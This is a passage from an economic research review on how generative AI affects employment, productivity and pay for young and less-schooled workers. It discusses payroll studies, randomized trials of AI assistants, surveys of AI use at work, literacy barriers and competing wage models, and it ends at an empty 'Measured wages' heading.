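The most serious objection is that exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Office work held up better than most work early in the pandemic. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking in mid-2020, and then fell by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took relative employment in these jobs well below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

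Still, the pace of the decline hardly changed. Thirteen points in about two and a half years and 17 points in just over three and a half both come to about five points a year. If ChatGPT had started a new trend, we might expect a visible break at the end of 2022. The declines in the two periods could have different causes, but their similar pace weakens the case for AI. The survey evidence for a break is stronger, because Dominski and colleagues found almost no decline among young workers when they ran the same comparison for three-year periods ending between late 2021 and autumn 2022.

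American interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates mainly hurt construction and other industries that depend on borrowing, where exposure to AI is low. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the payroll estimate at 0.18, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. The sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and may capture the effects on office work poorly, but interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap.

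Remote work is a better one. Employers may be less willing to take on beginners whom they have to train from a distance, and exposed jobs are often jobs that people can do from home. The two main American studies get different answers when they adjust for it:

- In the payroll data, the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 falls only from 0.18 to 0.15.
- In the survey data, the loss for workers under 30 falls from 8.2 to between 4.4 and 7.6 log points, depending on how Dominski and colleagues measure remote work.

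Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link with AI almost disappeared. Their sources probably cover less-schooled workers poorly, since few cleaners or warehouse workers keep a professional profile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed jobs also did worse among occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks. Remote work therefore cannot explain the whole decline in clerical jobs. It is harder to rule out remote work as the explanation for call centres, which can let staff work from home or move the work abroad.

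A general slowdown in hiring could also produce the pattern. People typically enter graduate jobs at 22 or later, so a slowdown would affect workers aged 22 to 25 more in those jobs than in kitchens or warehouses, where many of their peers already have a few years' experience. This explanation applies less to people without a degree. The payroll data show a similar split between exposed and unexposed jobs that don't require one, and young people start those jobs at more similar ages.

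Problems at particular companies do not fully explain the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers within the same firm, employment still fell by about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next, relative to the least exposed. These estimates are less dependable than the simple comparison. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in a summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices since earlier versions.

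AI is thus a plausible cause of part of the decline in clerical and customer service hiring. The losses are largest where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern we would not expect if interest rates or remote work were the cause. AI's share of the decline is much less certain.

### Why the payroll figures are larger than the survey figures

Compared with American employers as a whole, the ADP sample has too many manufacturers, wholesalers and large firms, and too few shops, restaurants and hotels, where many less-schooled people work. It also includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, which favours successful companies. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3%, compared with 3.1% nationally. When firms that joined or left are included, employment fell by 3.7%, though the gap between exposed and unexposed young workers remains similar.

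Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how well the findings generalise by comparing them with 2022 to 2024 data from the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. The table shows employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Sector | ADP payrolls | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points (not significant) |
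| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources give similar results for private-sector offices but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration, which altered the weight it gives to different people in the 2024 survey. Without weights, the overall gap in the survey is −4.7 points. Young people who could not find office jobs at ADP's clients may also have found them with employers outside the sample. That would matter a good deal here, since the lower-income office workers whom Kneebone and Holmes studied often worked in health care or social services.

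The national survey gives little support for an economy-wide shortfall as large as 19%, but it ends in 2024, and the payroll gap has widened since then. Government payroll records cover far more firms than ADP's and show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry, but they do not record occupations.

### People who did not finish high school

None of these studies measures literacy or reports results for people without a high-school diploma. The payroll study's only education data is how many graduates work in each occupation. Dominski and colleagues group together everyone without a four-year degree, including people one course short of finishing. Pew combines people who finished high school with the much smaller group who did not.

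Such a result would be hard to get from surveys, because so few workers with little schooling do work that is exposed to AI. In a 2023 analysis, the Pew Research Center found that half of workers without a high-school diploma, and a third of those with only a diploma, were in the least exposed jobs. A monthly survey of 60,000 households will therefore include very few people with little schooling in exposed jobs, such as receptionists who left school at 16.

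Competition from people who would otherwise have done office work may matter more to workers with little schooling or low literacy, but comparing exposed and unexposed occupations is a poor way to detect it. For example, if the number of young people working in a town's warehouses grows from 100 to 110, but 20 of the 110 would have become receptionists or call-centre staff a few years earlier, only 90 jobs are left for the people who used to fill all 100. The payroll study would still show 10% growth in an unexposed job.

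## Working with AI: experiments, use at work and the limits set by literacy

Employment figures show how many people have jobs, but not whether AI helps them do those jobs better. Researchers can test that in trials by giving some people an AI assistant and comparing their work with that of people without one. In most trials so far, the weaker performers gained more than the stronger ones. But most trials were limited to a single occupation, such as consulting or software development, where workers tend to have similar schooling. Only a few compared people with more and less schooling, and those did not test how well participants could read.

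### A business problem with and without AI

The most direct evidence on schooling comes from an experiment in Argentina in late 2025. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 an office problem to solve and chose at random who could use AI. The lower-education group had 520 people, all with a high-school diploma. About two-thirds had stopped there, and the rest had completed less than half of a college or university program. The 654 people in the higher-education group had completed more than half of such a program, and most had finished it.

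Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. An attached report with text, a chart and a table contained the information needed to work out the cause. Participants had to write back explaining the cause and proposing a solution. The AI group could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. A short tutorial explained how to ask for help. The best answers earned a gift card worth about $18, or roughly 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage.

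The table gives scores in standard deviations (SD), with the average for the lower group without AI set at zero.

| Measure | Lower group, no AI | Lower group, AI | Higher group, no AI | Higher group, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (SD) | 0 | 1.242 | 0.548 | 1.382 |
| Found the cause of the problem | 49.5% | 84.1% | 64.7% | 88.1% |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Later questions without AI (SD) | 0 | 0.171 | 0.300 | 0.371 |

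Without AI, the groups were 0.548 SD apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group did better than about 71% of the lower group. AI raised scores by 1.242 SD in the lower group and 0.834 SD in the higher group, which reduced the gap to 0.139 SD. The share of the gap that AI closed was:

(0.548 − 0.139) / 0.548 ≈ 75%

The lower group with AI also did much better than the higher group without it. The remaining gap is not statistically significant and could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.3 standard deviations. Content improved about as much as writing, so the AI did more than correct spelling.

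These figures measure the effect of having access to AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it. About a fifth of the lower group never used the assistant during the task, and some people in the comparison group seem to have used AI against the rules. Access raised the share of people using AI by about 70 percentage points in both the lower and higher groups. Dividing the gains by that increase gives a rough estimate of the effect of using AI, about 1.8 SD for the lower group and 1.2 SD for the higher.

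A language model graded the answers and could have favoured text written by another language model. To check for this, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand without knowing who had used AI. Their scores correlated with the model's at more than 0.9, so biased grading is unlikely to explain the result.

The finding does not extend to people with low literacy. Everyone in the lower group had finished high school and had to use a personal computer, which made it slightly harder to recruit people with less schooling. Cruces and colleagues had also piloted the problem to make sure this group could complete it without AI. Some people with a high-school diploma read at Level 1 or below, but they would probably have struggled with the report and may have been among the 35% of eligible people who did not finish the experiment.

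### After the AI was taken away

Immediately after the task, participants explained the cause of the problem to the imaginary boss and answered two multiple-choice questions, all without AI. In the lower group, people who had used AI for the task scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not. In the higher group, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. On average, people who had used AI understood the problem at least as well as people who had worked alone. The test covered only that problem, minutes after the task, and did not measure whether participants could solve a new one.

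People worked in very different ways, which the average does not show. Cruces and colleagues divided participants with access to AI by how long they spent on the problem and how much of it they asked the AI to help with. The table shows the results for the lower group.

| Time on the problem | Help requested from AI | Share of group | Score with AI (SD) | Later score without AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
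| Longer | More | 27% | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| Shorter | More | 21% | 1.90 | 0.02 |
| Longer | Less or none | 26% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Shorter | Less or none | 26% | 0.56 | −0.24 |

People who asked for a lot of help and finished quickly wrote emails as good as those of people who took their time, so an employer who saw only the emails could not have told the two groups apart. Afterwards, those who had finished quickly did no better than the average person who had worked without AI. Participants chose how to work, so the table doesn't prove that spending longer improved their understanding, but adjusting for age, schooling and work experience barely changed the pattern.

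The chat logs help explain why a gap may have remained. Both groups sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the problem's parts. Around two-thirds of users told the AI to draft the reply. But the higher group gave somewhat more detailed instructions and was about 7 percentage points more likely to begin with a highly specific request. People in the lower group were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text into their answer unchanged. These differences are modest, which fits the small gap in scores.

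### Why other trials found different results

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI assistance in a real workplace, followed 5,172 customer support agents working for a large American software company. The company gradually introduced a chatbot that monitored customers' messages and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. With the chatbot, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least skilled and least experienced resolved about 30% more. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations declined slightly.

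Agents who had been in the job for two months did as well with AI as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. Some of this improvement was lasting learning. During software outages, when the AI's suggestions stopped, agents still worked faster than they had before they had the AI, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. This is better evidence of learning than the Argentine questions, because the agents were dealing with new customers. Their written English also became more fluent, customers were politer to them, and fewer new agents quit.

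"Less skilled" here refers to the agents' earlier performance, as it did for the Yokohama taxi drivers, not to their schooling. The agents also had to read and write well enough to be hired to answer customers in writing.

*No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023), a British study, found that ChatGPT did not narrow the performance gap between education groups. In July 2023 the researchers gave three tasks to 1,041 people of working age, encouraging about half to use ChatGPT and telling the rest not to use AI. Participants improved an angry, badly spelt email, assessed two opposing essays on universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage from an American law-school entrance test. ChatGPT raised scores by 0.61 SD on the email, 0.41 SD on the essays and 0.92 SD on the passage, and people with and without a university degree gained about equally. Age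 made more difference, with people over 50 gaining less than those under 36.

Part of the explanation is that the British tasks left less of a gap to close. Without AI, graduates did significantly better only on the law-school passage, whereas Cruces and colleagues had designed their problem to be harder for people with less schooling. All the British participants also had a ChatGPT account, compared with only about one in six of the people the survey company first asked, so those without a degree were probably unusually comfortable with the technology. The trial was also small enough that AI could have narrowed the gap by 0.2 SD without the result being statistically significant.

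*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the least encouraging result, from a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave a business adviser powered by GPT-4 to owners chosen at random and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. But according to a working-paper version, owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, and differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

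In Argentina, the AI had read a report that contained the correct diagnosis, so a person who pasted in the AI's whole answer would usually have been right. But a shopkeeper who asks an AI how to earn more may get five sensible suggestions, such as cutting prices or stocking a new product, and no document shows which one suits her shop. If she chooses badly, she loses money she would have kept without the AI.

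An American experiment also suggests that skill in using AI matters. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 university students, mostly engineers, study a technical subject for three days with or without ChatGPT. Their gains depended on their skill at asking the AI questions and checking its answers, not on their grades or previous knowledge. Students who were weak at this gained little or did worse. Giving beginners an outline of what to study made their results less uneven. Students rated their own skill with AI before the experiment, so the measure may partly reflect confidence. They were also unlike workers with low literacy.

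The results are consistent with each other if AI helps less-schooled people most when it has all the information it needs and using its answer takes little judgment. Much clerical work meets those conditions, at least in part. Employers also have the least need for a worker to put the question to the AI under those conditions.

### Trials cannot show a job disappearing

The economist Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts the results of these trials but disputes the common inference that AI will reduce inequality overall. He points out that everyone in a trial does the same task, while in the economy people with different schooling usually do different ones. If AI makes well-paid office work much more productive and barely affects cleaning or cooking, inequality between occupations could grow even as AI narrows differences within each task.

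Within a firm, a beginner may answer routine queries while a senior colleague handles important clients. A trial that gives both the same query may find that the beginner gains more from AI, but this does not show that the beginner's usual work is easier to automate.

Lichtinger's other objection is that a trial gives AI to people who are already doing the work. It therefore cannot detect an employer that cuts a position or never advertises it. Suppose a support centre has 1,000 agents who each resolve two problems an hour. If AI raises that by 15%, to 2.3 problems, the centre can handle the same 2,000 problems with:

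2,000 / 2.3 ≈ 870 agents

The centre needs 130 fewer people unless customers bring 15% more problems, and it can make that reduction by not replacing those who leave. The trial would still count as a success, because every remaining agent is more productive and the newest have improved most.

In the Argentine logs, 64% of the people who used the assistant submitted answers containing AI text pasted in full. Cruces and colleagues did not report how the AI would have scored alone. If it would have scored about as well as those people did, an employer could give it the report directly and do without the worker.

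Customer service provides both the best evidence that AI helps beginners and some of the clearest signs that employers are hiring fewer of them. Lichtinger's research with Seyed Hosseini found that employment of junior staff fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond say that when novices become more productive, firms may hire more of them or develop AI to replace them. The researchers cannot tell which happened because their data do not cover wages or total demand for workers.

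The objection limits what the trials can predict but doesn't make their findings wrong. AI is likely to make work easier for a high-school graduate who already has a job that involves writing. It may also let people do jobs they could not have done before, which would affect pay through competition as well as productivity.

### Who uses AI at work

In the trials, everyone in the AI group could use the same assistant, but at work, people with less schooling use AI much less. The table combines two American surveys, reported in *How are Americans using AI?*, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), from the U.S. Census Bureau.

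| Survey question | No high-school diploma | High-school diploma | Some college or associate degree | Bachelor's degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI professionally (Brookings, June 2025) | 5% | 12% | 20% | 33% |
| Has used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise information (Census, March 2026) | 16% (combined) | 16% (combined) | 25% | 46% |
| Used AI at work last week, among people who have used it there (Census, March 2026) | 59% (combined) | 59% (combined) | 62% | 75% |

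Brookings surveyed only about 1,160 people, and its percentages include adults without jobs. Less-schooled adults are less likely to be in work, so these figures exaggerate the gap between more-schooled and less-schooled workers. The Census Bureau asked only about workers and still found that graduates were nearly three times as likely as less-schooled workers to use AI to understand information. The gap is much smaller in the last row, which suggests that the groups differ mainly in whether they use AI at work at all.

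The share of workers with a degree who did at least some of their work with AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, according to Pew figures in The Spokesman-Review (2025).

Much of the gap arises because people with different schooling do different work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, ranging from 1.5% in the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI to almost a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Within occupations, workers with a higher-education qualification were also more likely to use AI, especially in more exposed occupations. The same was true of workers who had a say in how their workplace was run.

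Exposure scores poorly predict AI use in the clerical jobs where AI might help people without a degree. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed American workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. They compared the share of people using AI in each occupation with the share predicted by its exposure score.

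| Occupation | Use generative AI at work | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% | 20.6% |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 55.9% | 30.1% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |

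Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have limited technical skills or little incentive to use AI, or may be barred from putting confidential data into it. A medical receptionist, for example, may not be allowed to paste a patient's message into a chatbot. Drivers and machine operators often have more freedom in how they work. Receptionists' low use of AI doesn't protect their jobs if an employer installs AI to answer the phone.

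The high figures for manual jobs need more caution. These are the occupations furthest from the prediction, so chance has probably exaggerated the differences. Some of the figures may be based on as few as 20 people. Respondents also belonged to a paid online survey panel, and a construction worker who takes surveys online may be more comfortable with computers than most of his colleagues.

Among people doing the same task, schooling explains little about who uses AI. The task itself explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding schooling, age, race and sex raises this only to 13%, but allowing for consistent differences between individuals raises it to 44%. So some people use AI for nearly everything they can, while colleagues with a similar background do not.

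Practice may be one reason. Bick and colleagues found that users with at least six months' experience used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, and that using it for some tasks made people more likely to use it for others. If so, workers whose jobs offer few uses for AI would be at a disadvantage when applying for jobs that require it, because they get less practice.

Employers do little to offset this. Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit, surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in November 2025. Its report, *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), found that 31% of people without a four-year degree had received AI training at work, compared with 37% of all respondents, and that 36% of people without a degree had been able to give their employer a view on how to use AI, compared with 43% of all workers. The training figures are rough, since the 31% for people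 without a degree is lower than the survey's separate figures for women (34%) and men (42%) in that group.

### What weak reading prevents

Most chatbots work through text. A user has to put a request into words, understand the reply and decide whether to trust it. Weak reading skills affect these steps to different degrees.

Writing the request may be the easiest difficulty to get around. In Argentina, people with less schooling wrote about as much to the AI as people with more schooling. Their instructions were less detailed but still produced large gains. All of them could write, though, and someone who can barely spell may avoid typing to a chatbot for the same reason they avoid sending emails. Speaking instead of typing removes much of that difficulty, but the speaker still has to know what to ask for.

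A chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs of advice and conditions, far longer than the short texts a Level 1 reader can manage. At the reading speeds the OECD measured, 20 simple sentences would take a Level 1 reader two minutes and the strongest readers 80 seconds. In the Argentine trial, AI saved the lower group only about a minute, and slow reading could use up much of a saving that size. A user can ask for a shorter answer in plainer words, or have the phone read it aloud.

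Checking the reply is probably the hardest part. Suppose a warehouse worker asks an AI about sick pay, and it replies that he can take ten paid days a year. The employer's policy allows ten days, but only after a year's service. To notice the missing condition, he has to find the right passage in the policy and compare it with the reply. A Level 1 reader cannot do that reliably. Having the reply read aloud doesn't help much, because the condition appears only in the policy.

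The ability to check AI answers would matter less if AI were more accurate. If an AI gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and a strong reader catches 4 of them, that reader acts on one wrong answer, while someone who cannot check acts on all five. If the AI gets only 1 in 100 wrong, checking can prevent at most one mistake. But a more accurate AI is also more capable of doing the work without the employee.

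Specialists in adult literacy worry that AI will make weak reading harder to notice. In Axios' *AI is masking America's "post-literate" workforce*, Amanda Bergson-Shilcock of the National Skills Coalition says workers have always found ways to hide reading problems, such as asking relatives or colleagues for help, and AI may be giving them another. A worker who produces fluent emails with AI may get through probation, then struggle with a safety instruction when AI is unavailable. Stephen Reder, a linguist at Portland State University, expects AI to increase the demand for basic skills.

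These are informed opinions, not measurements. They are consistent with what happened in Argentina, where some participants handed in good answers that they could not explain well afterwards. But hiding a weakness can also benefit the worker. Someone who does a physical job well and fails only at writing the weekly report may keep the job because AI writes it, and a wrong word in that report may do little harm. Whether AI helps such a person on balance depends on how often the job requires them to judge an important text, and no survey of AI use records this.

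### Spoken and visual tools

Developers are testing AI that lets people who read poorly speak instead of type, but mostly outside the workplace. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a voice agent that phones users and fills in a form from their answers. Its developers are piloting it in rural Maharashtra, India, with low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers enrolling in a health programme for pregnancy and the months after birth.

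Filling in a form by phone is difficult because callers hesitate or correct themselves halfway through an answer, and later questions depend on earlier ones. If the agent mishears a "no" as a "yes", it may then ask a series of questions that do not apply. The developers added a separate program that checks each answer against fixed rules. It corrected many of the mistakes, and with its help smaller, cheaper AI models completed forms at least as well as the most advanced ones. A job application or a delivery record involves similar steps, so the same design could be useful at work, though the pilot did not test this.

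Older research supports speech as a way for people with low literacy to use technology, provided that the speech system works well. *FormBharo* cites an experiment in which people, whether or not they read well, completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech system than by pressing numbers on a telephone keypad. But when speech recognition was poor, users preferred the keypad. Speech recognition would be harder in a noisy kitchen or loading bay.

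*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026), another Indian study, compared three ways of surveying 315 married women in four rural districts. Some women answered a volunteer who read out a paper questionnaire, while others spoke to a basic voice system or an AI agent. The AI agent spoke slowly, used respectful forms of address and let women skip questions. The researchers assigned these methods to volunteers based on what was practical, not at random, so differences between the groups could reflect the volunteers or the villages. They also defined their low-literacy group as women without an undergraduate degree, which would include many fluent readers.

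Pictures can replace text as well, as the map in the Yokohama taxi app did. This worked because the question was built into the app and the answer was a direction to drive in. Drivers could also check the advice without reading, by seeing how soon a passenger appeared.

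## Pay: simpler tasks, lower entry barriers and more competition

AI can raise low pay by letting people do better-paid work that used to be too difficult for them. It can also reduce pay in those jobs, because more people compete for them, and it may lead former office workers to look for jobs in shops and kitchens. Economists who model these effects disagree about whether inequality will fall or rise, and wage data so far show little change.

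### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on a job's pay depends on which tasks it removes. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more training or knowledge, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment grows. They assume that each worker has to do all the tasks left to people, and that people who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones.

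Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the work of solving problems. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as checking stock against rules and calculating prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. The table shows changes in the number of American jobs and in typical hourly pay after inflation.

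| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less in 2018. Autor and Thompson tested whether this pattern was general by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured the expertise each occupation required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that came to require more expertise, and the reverse tended to happen in those that came to require less.

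The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, so a job can become easier and still employ fewer people. Autor and Thompson also accept that there may be fewer accounting clerks simply because each now gets through more work.

The changes to inventory clerks' work were bad for people already in the job but possibly good for people outside it. A cleaner on $11 an hour would gain by becoming an inventory clerk at $12.43. New clerks like this also lower the average, so the 13% fall in pay probably overstates the loss for clerks who stayed. Workers with low literacy benefit only if the machine removes the need to read. They would still be shut out of the job if it did the arithmetic but someone had to read a page of exceptions each morning.

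### A forecast of large gains for low-paid workers

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives the most optimistic detailed forecast. In its model, AI can change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at the task by the same proportion, automation gives it to a machine, and simplification lowers the skill it requires. Simplification directly helps only people who had too little of that skill.

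The model rates skills and tasks on a seven-point scale. A worker whose skill falls short of what a task requires is less productive at it, by an amount that grows quickly with the gap:

productivity, relative to a task within the worker's ability = exp(−0.044 × gap²)

The table applies this formula to a task that AI makes one step easier.

| Worker's gap before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
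|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 step | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 2 steps | 84% | 96% | 14% |
| 3 steps | 67% | 84% | 25% |

For reading, level 2 on this scale means following step-by-step instructions for filling in a form, and level 4 means understanding an email from management about new personnel policies. The model combines reading with related abilities into one verbal skill. Its formula implies that a worker at level 2 in a job that requires level 4 is only 16% less productive than a fully qualified one. An employer might not hire someone who cannot understand such emails at all, so the model probably overstates how easily poor readers could enter these jobs.

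The study takes 19,530 tasks from the O\*NET database. Language models rated the skills each task requires and how far AI could speed it up, take it over or simplify it. Job histories, wages and test scores come from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. The tests covered paragraph comprehension and word knowledge, so this is one of the few studies in the field with any measure of reading, but it reports no separate results for people with low literacy.

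Althoff and Reichardt then looked for the values that best reproduced the wages and job choices in the survey. The 0.044, for example, comes from comparing the pay of people whose skills matched their jobs well with the pay of people whose skills matched badly, after adjusting for the tendency to choose jobs that suit their talents. They then added AI and let workers change occupations until supply matched demand. In their moderate scenario, AI saves a quarter of working time on average, can do 22% of tasks alone and typically makes a task one step easier.

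In that scenario, average wages eventually rise by 28%. The ratio of high pay (the 90th percentile) to low pay (the 10th) falls by 24%, or by 13% if AI progresses slowly and 33% if it progresses rapidly. The largest percentage gains are near the bottom, and people at the very top gain almost nothing. Augmentation and automation account for the rise in average pay. Simplification slightly reduces the average, because people learn less from easier work, but without it inequality would rise a little rather than fall.

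Verbal skills lose more value than manual or mathematical skills, but this gives poor readers only a small advantage. Each step down in verbal skill adds the equivalent of about 0.8% of pay to a new worker's lifetime benefit, which averages 37%. Average pay rises most in cleaning and building maintenance, which also lose workers, presumably because some cleaners leave for jobs that AI has made easier.

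SIEPR, the Stanford institute that supported the research, says in its summary, *Study: Lower-skilled workers earn more in an AI world*, that lower-skilled workers stand to earn at least 15 to 45% more over a lifetime. The paper gives that range for current workers generally, though the lowest-skilled gain most.

### The assumptions behind the forecast

The main forecast assumes that everyone adopts AI, but people with less schooling use it less. Althoff and Reichardt use this difference to estimate that adoption costs 28% of output for the slowest learners and 22% for the fastest. With these costs included, the pay ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. Gains for low-paid workers would then come largely at the expense of better-paid ones.

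The model also has no unemployment. A receptionist whose job disappears moves straight to another occupation, and the switch is assumed to be equivalent to a 29% loss of wages. In the model, firms compete for workers, so pay rises with productivity, but real employers may keep some of the gain as profit. The forecast covers only generative AI, so it leaves out robots that might take over cleaning or freight moving.

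The results also depend heavily on language models' ratings of how far AI simplifies each task, for which job advertisements offer some support. Since 2022, advertisements have required less expertise in occupations that the ratings identify as easier to simplify. By early 2026, the relative decline had reached 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. This suggests that entry barriers are falling, but it is not evidence that pay is rising for the people who enter these occupations.

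### Lower barriers against higher productivity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, reach a less hopeful conclusion from similar ingredients. In their model a worker can enter an occupation only with enough expertise for it. AI lowers that threshold by taking over hard tasks or making them easier, which brings in new competitors. It also makes people already in the job more productive, which increases demand for their work. For a single occupation, the two effects combine roughly as follows:

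change in pay ≈ [(σ − 1) × P − N] / (σ + ε)

P is the share of working time that AI saves. N is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job at current pay, divided by the number already in it. σ measures how strongly demand shifts towards an occupation's work when that work becomes cheaper, and ε measures how many more workers a pay rise attracts.

Suppose AI saves medical records clerks 15% of their time and brings in newcomers equal to 30% of the workforce, and that ε is 1. Hosseini and Lichtinger set σ at 5, which gives:

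(4 × 0.15 − 0.30) / 6 = +5%

Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates, which gives a pay cut of about 8% in the same formula. When σ is close to 1, cheaper work brings in little extra revenue, so higher productivity raises pay only slightly and the newcomers have more effect on it. This helps explain why productivity gains barely affect inequality in one model and strongly increase it in the other.

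The table shows Hosseini and Lichtinger's results for the whole economy, converted into pay ratios. These ratios cover pay differences between occupations but not within them.

| Effects of AI included | Ratio of high to low pay (90th to 10th percentile) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 | |
| Lower entry barriers only | 2.90 | −9% |
| Higher productivity only | 3.88 | +22% |
| Both | 3.46 | +9% |

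Productivity gains widen the pay gap because AI saves more time in jobs that need more expertise. Lower entry barriers narrow it, mainly by reducing the pay advantage of fairly well-paid occupations. The very best-paid occupations face little new competition because few workers are close to qualifying for them. Low-paid jobs gain little productivity, but their pay rises as some workers leave for better jobs. Overall, inequality still rises because pay grows faster at the top.

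These moves take time. In a version of the model with retraining, AI reduces the average time needed to switch occupations from 1.15 years to 0.89, and about 80% of the effect on pay occurs within nine years. The main results also leave out the possibility that employers replace workers with AI. When Hosseini and Lichtinger include this, inequality can rise strongly or fall, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well.

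Early evidence from job advertisements fits the expertise argument better for pay than for employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of 39 countries in which advertised pay rose where automation increased the expertise a job needed, but not where automation reduced it. The consulting firm PwC analysed over a billion advertisements and found that pay grew faster in jobs where AI complements expertise than in jobs where it lowers the skill needed to enter. But the number of jobs where AI complements expertise also grew twice as fast, whereas Autor and Thompson's argument implies that employment should grow in the easier jobs instead.

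### Competition from displaced office workers

Office workers can compete for jobs that require less expertise, such as stocking shelves, but people who have only done those jobs may lack the expertise for office work such as keeping accounts.

According to David Autor's account in Quartz, many telephone operators and typists who lost their jobs to technology went into service work and pushed down its already low pay. Few of these workers were graduates, so this is a closer precedent for today's receptionists than for analysts or programmers.

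Graduates may nonetheless have become closer competitors for workers with less schooling. The FII Institute (2026) cites a Minneapolis Fed study which found that the pay advantage of American graduates has largely stagnated since the early 2000s, partly because employers can more easily substitute other workers for them. Graduates still earned about 80% more than people with only a high-school diploma in 2024, so most would probably take a warehouse or kitchen job only if they had no better option.

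There is no direct evidence yet that AI is pushing graduates into such jobs, partly because the payroll data do not show what work people would otherwise have done.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's formula gives a rough estimate of how much pay could fall. If former office workers added 5% to the number of people wanting cleaning jobs and productivity did not change, cleaners' pay would fall by 0.8% with σ at 5, or 1.9% with σ at 1.57. But employers cannot legally cut the pay of cleaners already on the minimum wage, so they would turn some applicants away instead.

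Some forecasts of rising pay in service work leave out this competition. In Jackson and Kanik (2026), *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, workers whom AI can replace earn less as AI gets cheaper, while pay for nurses, shop staff and some other service workers keeps pace with the economy. Displaced workers in this model can move only into producing AI, for example by checking its output. If they could also become shop assistants, shop assistants' pay would rise less. Althoff and Reichardt allow displaced workers to enter any occupation and still forecast pay gains at the bottom, because enough people move up to offset those who move down. That balance might not hold if many people trying to move up were unemployed for long periods or failed to get hired.

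### Measured wages

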